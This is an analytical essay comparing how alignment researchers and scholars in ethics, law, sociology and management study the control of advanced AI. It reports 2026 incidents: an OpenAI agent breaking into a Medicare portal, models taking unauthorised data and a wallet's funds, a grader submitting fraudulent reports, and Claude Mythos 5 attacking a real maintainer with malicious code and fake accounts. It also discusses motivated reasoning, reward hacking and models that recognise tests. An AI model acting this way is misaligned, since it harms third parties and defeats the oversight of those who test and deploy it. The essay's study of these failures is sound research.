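AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about models that nobody can interpret. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often look inside the model in order to monitor or control it. Both groups complain about bad benchmarks and want better governance. Ethics researchers treat governance mainly as a way to hold someone liable, and safety researchers treat it mainly as a way to make systems reliable.

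Other topics appear almost entirely on one side. Only the ethics papers discuss racial disparity, facial recognition, or people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. They are also almost the only ones to use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design it. Only the safety papers discuss catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, or what the world might be like after AGI arrives.

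If ethics papers do not discuss a world with AGI, much of the overlap between the fields concerns present systems. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could agree about benchmarks and still have nothing to tell each other about controlling a machine more capable than its makers.

Values are the topic that brings the communities together. Normative and moral reasoning is a subject of 31% of the papers that work on a joint problem, 31% of those that reject the other side's framing, and 10% of those that don't engage with the other side. Researchers who want to bridge the fields take a safety method, such as learning a reward from human preferences, and ask whose preferences to use. Their opponents doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Gabriel, a philosopher, raised much the same questions.

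None of the 59 papers that join the fields addresses robustness to attack, which one in five disengaged papers takes up. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group discuss whether AI systems that are each safe might be unsafe together, the question that Perrow's theory of accidents could most help to answer.

### How the search decides what counts as safety research

The size and character of "AI safety" change a good deal from one study to the next, because each study draws the boundary differently.

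*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers. The two researchers selected these from 2,666 papers found at the end of 2023 in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that cover many disciplines, and 117 more found by following references from 11 influential works. The largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes work on systems that resist correction and on existential risk.

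They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft and power stations reliable. This would be good news for human factors researchers, who already belong to that tradition. However, the breadth they found is partly a result of their search terms. A paper qualified for the first stage if it was about AI and contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A statistician's paper on making a classifier robust to mislabelled photographs would qualify, even if the statistician had never thought about AGI.

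The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it acknowledges are central to some safety researchers. It therefore fairly represents what had passed peer review by November 2023, but covers little of what the alignment community spends its time on.

Human factors researchers reviewed a much narrower set of literature. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the risks of AGI. They found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. Eleven articles met their criteria, and the bibliographies of those articles yielded another five. Of the 16, eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing risk standards or laws, and one was a survey of public opinion.

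The review included only sixteen articles, mostly because its criteria limited it to journals. They excluded conference papers, preprints, books and anything on a website, which ruled out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and all forum posts. The search terms also left out "alignment". Nearly a third of the final set came from bibliographies, which suggests that the keywords missed relevant work even in journals.

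At the other extreme, *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, maps the people who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they chose the papers by hand, with help from LessWrong's list of its best posts and several expert reading lists.

The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and chains of co-authors connect more than 95% of these authors. Fewer than 10% have had more than one kind of affiliation across these papers, or more than one employer, but this group makes up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often link others. Many in this group moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce the most papers but collaborate less with outsiders than universities do.

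So the safety community has few divisions between companies, universities and non-profits. The map cannot show whether the community as a whole is cut off from outside researchers, because the students began with papers that insiders recommend to one another. Forum readers raised a similar objection. One thought that adding the papers from fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500, and another pointed out that roughly 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. The students had considered studying citations but could not find a convincing method for a field of posts and preprints.

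### What some outside proposals cite

Reference lists show in more detail how the communities borrow from one another. The examples here come from a handful of works, so they illustrate kinds of borrowing but not how common each kind is.

McLean and colleagues, who are human factors specialists, cite Bostrom repeatedly in their introduction, along with Yampolskiy, the risk researcher Seth Baum, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. One of their 16 eligible articles, which Bostrom co-wrote, proposes an "oracle" AI that can only answer questions. They clearly knew the alignment community's founding arguments and had read them in books and journals.

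The philosopher Nyholm likewise responds to Bostrom and Russell, while Hernandez Delgado, writing on law-following AI, uses newer experiments on language models. In management research, Grote, Parker and Crowston cite Shneiderman.

These examples suggest that outsiders may be reading different parts of the alignment literature. Someone who knows alignment from Bostrom's 2014 book will argue about a single machine with a fixed goal, while someone who reads recent experiments will argue about language models that behave well only when observed. A citation database would show both as citing the alignment community, although they address different problems.

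An alignment paper's reference list can look very different. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites many preprints, several posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a company-style research blog, and an entry in a forum's "shortform" section, where members leave brief notes. It also cites a RAND Corporation memorandum from 1962, so its sources are not all recent. A lawyer checking them would spend much of the time on websites that law libraries do not catalogue.

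Critics of the alignment community can also read its work carefully. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) refers to a well-known research plan for learning rewards from people, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and the page on which MIRI describes itself. A simple count would correctly record these references as contact between the critics and the community, but the paper's title makes clear that they don't indicate agreement.

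Alignment papers also borrow from other fields. Google DeepMind's plan for AGI cites research on how people come to over-rely on machines, and *ARCHES* draws on studies of high-reliability organisations. Only a count of references would show whether these are exceptions.

### The count that nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured how often journals of law, philosophy and sociology cite the alignment forums, or how often forum posts cite those journals. The existing studies come at the question from the side:

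| Study | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Co-authorship | Journals, preprints, forum posts |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Risks and methods | Forum posts, most preprints |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | References to the other field, shared topics | Forum posts, sociotechnical safety research |
| Frank and colleagues | References between whole academic fields | Everything since early 2019 |
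| McLean and colleagues | Journal articles on AGI risk | Conferences, preprints, books, forum posts |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Co-authorship | Work outside the community's canon |

The two studies that measure contact most directly also compare safety with ethics, rather than alignment research with the older disciplines. Roytburg and Miller, for instance, put "meaningful human control" on their ethics list, so they would count a conference paper about that theory as ethics but would not count an article about it in a philosophy journal.

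Forum posts are the hardest part to measure. According to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post by a forum member, the sites offered no easy way to cite a post in an academic paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety research moves too fast for traditional peer review, and that even writing a paper puts off researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Ideas also spread outside papers, for instance through the forecasting and prize competitions that Ahmed and colleagues observed for *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. If a lawyer took up an idea after a forecasting exercise, reference lists might not show it.

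A partial count of citations would still be feasible. LSE Impact Blog's *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (2017) used Scopus to find academic publications that cited posts on the blogs of the London School of Economics. Someone could search the reference lists of law reviews and philosophy journals for LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts in the same way. The count would be too low, because many authors cite the preprint of an idea that first appeared as a post. To count the forums' citations of journals, a program could collect the links in forum posts and pick out those that lead to journals.

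Such a study would need to account for how often each group would cite the other by chance. Suppose there are 900 alignment papers and 100 law articles on AGI, and every author picks 20 references at random from the thousand. On average, a law article would cite 18 alignment papers, while an alignment paper would cite two law articles. Alignment researchers would appear to ignore legal work, even though every author chose at random.

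Counting citations would also miss ideas that people use without citing anyone. An engineer who trains a model on raters' preferences has taken a position on what is valuable, even if the references include no philosophers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a study of this kind of influence, in which researchers hand-scored the philosophical positions of 94 influential alignment papers. They started from four widely cited papers, all about training models on human preferences or making them helpful and harmless. The same method could show whether a law review article and a forum post rest on the same assumptions, even if neither writer has heard of the other.

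## What do the communities assume differently, and what has each missed?

Researchers in different fields can agree that humans should control AGI and still disagree about almost everything else. Their typical assumptions look like this:

| Community | What needs controlling | Who controls it | Where danger comes from | How fast it arrives | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment community | A trained model | Its developer | Goals the model learned by mistake | Perhaps within weeks, once AI does AI research | Experiments on models, some mathematics |
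| Philosophy | A machine together with the people who use it | Someone who can answer for it, if anyone should | Power that nobody can check, whether a machine or its owner holds it | Seldom specified | Arguments and imagined cases |
| Sociology | Firms, states and machines that depend on one another | Owners, rival institutions or nobody | Complex systems, commercial pressure, concentrated ownership | Already here, and building up over years | Past accidents, the history of institutions |
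| Law | The conduct of AI agents and their makers | Legislatures, courts and regulators | People and machines that profit from breaking rules | Slowly enough to pass laws and hear cases | Statutes, precedents, models of incentives |
| Information and management research | A workplace, with its people, tools and records | Whoever has the information and the power to step in | Missing information, lost skills, blame in the wrong place | Gradually, as people come to rely on AI | Case studies, analyses of how work gets done |

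These are tendencies, and individuals depart from them. Kolt, a legal scholar, and Friederich, a philosopher, both worry about speed, for example.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how soon AGI will arrive and how fast it will then improve itself. Changing those assumptions could change which proposals someone prefers, even if they learned nothing new about law or machine learning. For example, a lawyer who became convinced that AGI would arrive in two years and then improve itself within weeks would lose interest in liability rules that courts take a decade to work out. An alignment researcher who expected AGI to take 40 years would have much less reason to prefer methods that developers can add to training now.

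Each community also tends to miss dangers that its usual evidence can't show. For example, experiments on a model can't reveal that its developer takes a month to pass on a warning. Someone who relies on the history of nuclear power could overlook the possibility that an AI model might behave more safely when it detects an inspection, because no reactor has done that. Three cases from 2026 have enough of a public record to compare what technical, legal and organisational accounts can each explain.

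### Ninety-two days after a break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

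OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of "billions" of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it in a daily check about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, 92 days after the break-in.

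OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident's direct implications were minor but called it "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

A technical account explains the break-in fairly well. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, it had a task to finish, and when one route closed it tried another. This is a small-scale version of the bottle factory example, since the agent did not need to want power or be hostile to Australians. But this account doesn't explain the 92 days, and it leaves out the flaw in the portal that let the agent in without an account or password.

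An organisational account explains most of them. OpenAI was responsible for 83. The first 54 are partly excusable, since one bad run is hard to find among billions. The next 29 are harder to excuse, because the security team already knew. Services Australia then lost some time because it received a warning about a government system through the same channel as tips from strangers. The break-in would still have happened if everyone had acted at once, because the agent had finished before most Australians were awake.

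The legal position is less clear. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had broken no law. Computer crime laws usually require that a person intended or knew about the unauthorised access, and possibly nobody did. A government review has therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

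The proposal sensibly avoids the question of what an agent intended. A court would still have to decide which steps are reasonable, and it would depend on alignment researchers, who disagree among themselves.

The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". In Information Age, the magazine's publisher, the Australian Computer Society, asks where the regulator would find people able to do its technical work. A duty to report would apply to the 29 days but not to the 54, because a company cannot report a breach it hasn't found. The law would also need to require companies to look for breaches.

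### Nineteen incidents and their graders

The Medicare breach was one of several lapses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents that OpenAI had made public by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

In one incident, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in the model's written reasoning. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. Its reasoning was that the wallet's details were public, so anyone could steal the money, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

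Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has suggested a possible technical cause for a different OpenAI incident, the hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Developers use automated graders to score a model's work during training. If a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model for it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. This explanation also fits the hospital data case, where OpenAI's grader marked some of the model's responses as incorrect and others as correct.

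A lawyer would object to the word "abandoned", because in ordinary property law owners abandon something only if they mean to give it up. Someone who carelessly leaves a wallet somewhere still owns it. The model misused the legal term as a dishonest clerk might, which supports the worry about law-following AI that a model can use its knowledge of the law to justify breaking it.

OpenAI used AI models to check AI models, which is an organisational problem because a grader is one more part that can fail, and it may fail for the same reasons as the model it is checking. On 6 October, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

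All three accounts depend on a list that OpenAI compiled, and nobody outside the company knows how complete it is. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI reviewed two billion runs and missed nine incidents for each one it found. Serious misconduct would then have occurred in about one run in ten million, and a tester who ran 10,000 trials would have had roughly a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it.

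That low rate would be an average over runs that mostly gave the model no reason to misbehave. Under other conditions, the rate can be above one in five.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

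The technical account is strongest here, because researchers could replay the incident and change one thing at a time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the exercise in a simulation from just before the attack. To the model's summary of its own earlier work, they added as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

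With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it carried out the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

One plain prohibition changed the model's conduct far more than 16 facts about who would get hurt. However, the prohibition appeared in the model's summary, where such instructions would not normally be, and with 25 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The result is encouraging for people who want AI agents to follow rules, and it is evidence against the hope that a model will work out the right conduct from the facts.

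Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, what the models said clearly differed from what they did in three of the seven.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. Sometimes it argued that responsible designers would never aim an exercise at a stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its tasks, but they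 had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

An organisational account starts with AISI's decision to allow internet access, which gave the agents the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were also off. Without the internet connection, nobody outside the exercise would have been at risk, whatever the model's reasoning. AISI paused its riskiest tests afterwards. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests.

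Anthropic had similar trouble with a connection it did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in tests built by a single outside partner. The tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then searched 481 million, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at one a minute would take a person working full time about 77 years. Anthropic used Claude to review them, which meant relying on a model from the family under investigation to look for that family's misconduct.

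The organisational account doesn't explain why the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 of AISI's 43 runs. It also can't explain why some models attack much more often than others in the same simulated setting.

A legal account has to start by finding someone responsible. A government institute ran the test, a company made the model, and apparently no human told it to attack a stranger. The law of agency has rules for agents who exceed their authority, and criminal law has wilful blindness, a concept close to motivated reasoning. In many courts, someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as having known it. These doctrines might help a court decide who should pay, but they offer no method for training a model to follow evidence towards a conclusion that would stop its work.

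### What economists already knew about rewards

Economists would not find the result surprising if training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and did little to reward restraint. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employers who can measure only part of a job may do better by weakening the reward for the part they can measure.

Suppose the hospital's supply agent has ten hours of computing time a night for two jobs. Looking for waste saves $1,000 an hour for the first five hours and $100 an hour after that. Checking for wards with unusual needs is worth $600 an hour to patients, but nobody can measure that benefit. If the agent is rewarded for every dollar it saves, it will spend all ten hours looking for waste and save $5,500. Splitting the time evenly would be worth $8,000. If the hospital stopped rewarding savings above $5,000, the agent would no longer have a reason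 to neglect the wards, but it would still need some other reason to check them.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, brought this literature into alignment research in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some of what matters is too hard to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that the rewards designers give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

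In an example from earlier safety research, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designer has not thought about a vase in the way, so the robot knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out that a human mover with a contract to carry boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the terms the contract leaves out. They concluded that AI systems would need similar support, and so would have to predict what a human community would find acceptable.

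In 2018 that prediction looked like the hard part. Language models have since become quite good at it, but the AISI test shows that they may not act on what they predict. With enough information, Mythos 5 could infer the unstated term that a security exercise gives nobody permission to attack strangers, but it still attacked one. A human mover knows to spare the vase and also has a motive to do so, either consideration for its owner or fear of having to pay for it. The comparison with contracts explains very well why instructions have gaps, but it explains less well why a machine that knows how to fill them would do so.

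### Ideas found twice

Alignment researchers call a version of the economists' problem "reward hacking", and Wiener described it in 1960, before either group did. Other ideas also appear on both sides under different names.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires that a system would still respond to the right reasons if circumstances changed. Goal misgeneralisation is one way to fail it. The philosophers add the question of whose reasons are the right ones, while alignment researchers have better methods for finding the circumstances in which a model fails.

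Elsner's checks and balances between AI agents resemble debate between AI models, since both use one machine to expose another's mistakes. Wilful blindness also resembles motivated reasoning, although courts use the first concept to assign guilt and researchers use the second to find faults in training.

When both communities arrive at the same idea, that is a sign the idea is sound if each reached it independently. The evidence that the communities seldom write together or discuss one another does not establish independence, because both may have taken the idea from Wiener or from economics.

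The communities can make avoidable mistakes when they don't read one another's work. A developer who uses one model to grade another with similar training can make a mistake that safety engineers could have pointed out. A lawyer who wants AI auditors to watch AI agents could learn from the debate experiments that help from two stronger models sometimes doesn't improve a weak judge's decisions.

### Losing control without a takeover

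Social scientists have long asked why institutions serve ordinary people at all, and the alignment community was also late to take up this question. Some of its writers had drawn on other fields earlier. Hanson recommended relying on law more than on values in 2009, and *ARCHES* borrowed from studies of high-reliability organisations in 2020. But in 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter found only one research agenda that covered AGI's economic and political consequences. Kulveit and colleagues made those consequences their main subject in 2025.

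Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which they call gradual disempowerment, does not depend on a machine that seeks power or a sudden jump in ability. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and thought. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. They believe people underrate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

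Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would cost it up to 60% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits came to supply 95%, the same strike would cost it at most 5%, and the government could ignore it.

Several pressures push in that direction. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Training a person takes years, but a firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power and pay it no minimum wage. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes replacing them even more attractive. The companies that gain can then spend their money on influencing policy and public opinion, so people could find it hard to protect their place in the economy through politics.

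People might get richer at first, even as they control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy.

Political scientists have seen a milder form of this in countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers often need little from their citizens. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norwegians kept doing most of the country's work, and AI could take over that work.

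Alignment researchers might object that people with well-aligned AI systems could ask those systems how to stop humans from gradually losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems isn't enough, because anyone who resists the pressure to hand over decisions may lose to those who don't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They and a more optimistic colleague would therefore disagree largely about whether people could agree on limits while they still had influence. Lawyers and sociologists know more about that than machine learning experts do, and Kulveit and colleagues do draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

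Parts of the alignment community still overlook institutions. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticizes some researchers for joining certain AI companies to help the "good guys" win.

### What outside proposals tend to miss

Many proposals from outside the alignment community assume that an inspector can find out how an AI system behaves by testing it. Australia, for example, plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently. An experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows that such test results can be hard to interpret.

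In a test of eight models across 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

A regulator that required a score of zero would approve those last two. But when GPT-5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more encouraging. However, the newer Anthropic models' reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers cannot tell how much of the later improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

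The bad scores are also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's output includes the claim that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while its output included the same claim.

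Few legal or management proposals consider that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Hernandez Delgado is an exception and treats false compliance as the main worry about law-following AI.

Copying causes trouble for any proposal that treats an AI system as an individual. A firm can get rid of a dishonest employee by dismissing them, but deleting one dishonest agent changes almost nothing if the firm keeps running 10,000 copies of it. Among legal scholars, O'Keefe cited copying as a reason to give AI agents legal duties of their own, and Salib and Goldstein left open how the law should tell one AI from another. Copying also makes problems easier to correct, because a developer can apply a fix to every copy it runs, while a hospital has to retrain its nurses one by one.

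Even the best investigations can lag behind AI development. AISI published its study of Mythos 5 within three months of the incident, which is fast for a government body, but by then a successor was already available for comparison. Australia plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027, in response to a break-in that lasted a morning. Legislators can partly compensate for such delays by imposing duties that do not depend on any particular model, such as a duty to search for incidents.

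People outside the alignment community perhaps find it hardest to appreciate that nobody can simply write a rule into a trained model. A statute can forbid an AI agent to commit fraud, and a management researcher can call the agent a steward. But the developer can only train the model to break the rule less often, and this training often fails to carry over to new situations.

Suppose training reduces an agent's violations of a rule to one in every 10,000 tempting situations, and its copies together meet a million such situations a day. They will still break the rule about 100 times a day. If the law tolerated no violations, nobody could lawfully run the agent. Otherwise, lawmakers would have to decide how many violations to tolerate, and for which crimes.

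Grote, Parker and Crowston offer a partial way around the problem by asking developers to limit where a system may operate, which does not require the system to follow rules perfectly. UK AISI reached a similar view after its own incident, and now says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". A testing institute can do much of its work without an internet connection, but a company that sells AI agents to book hotels and order medicines needs them to be online.
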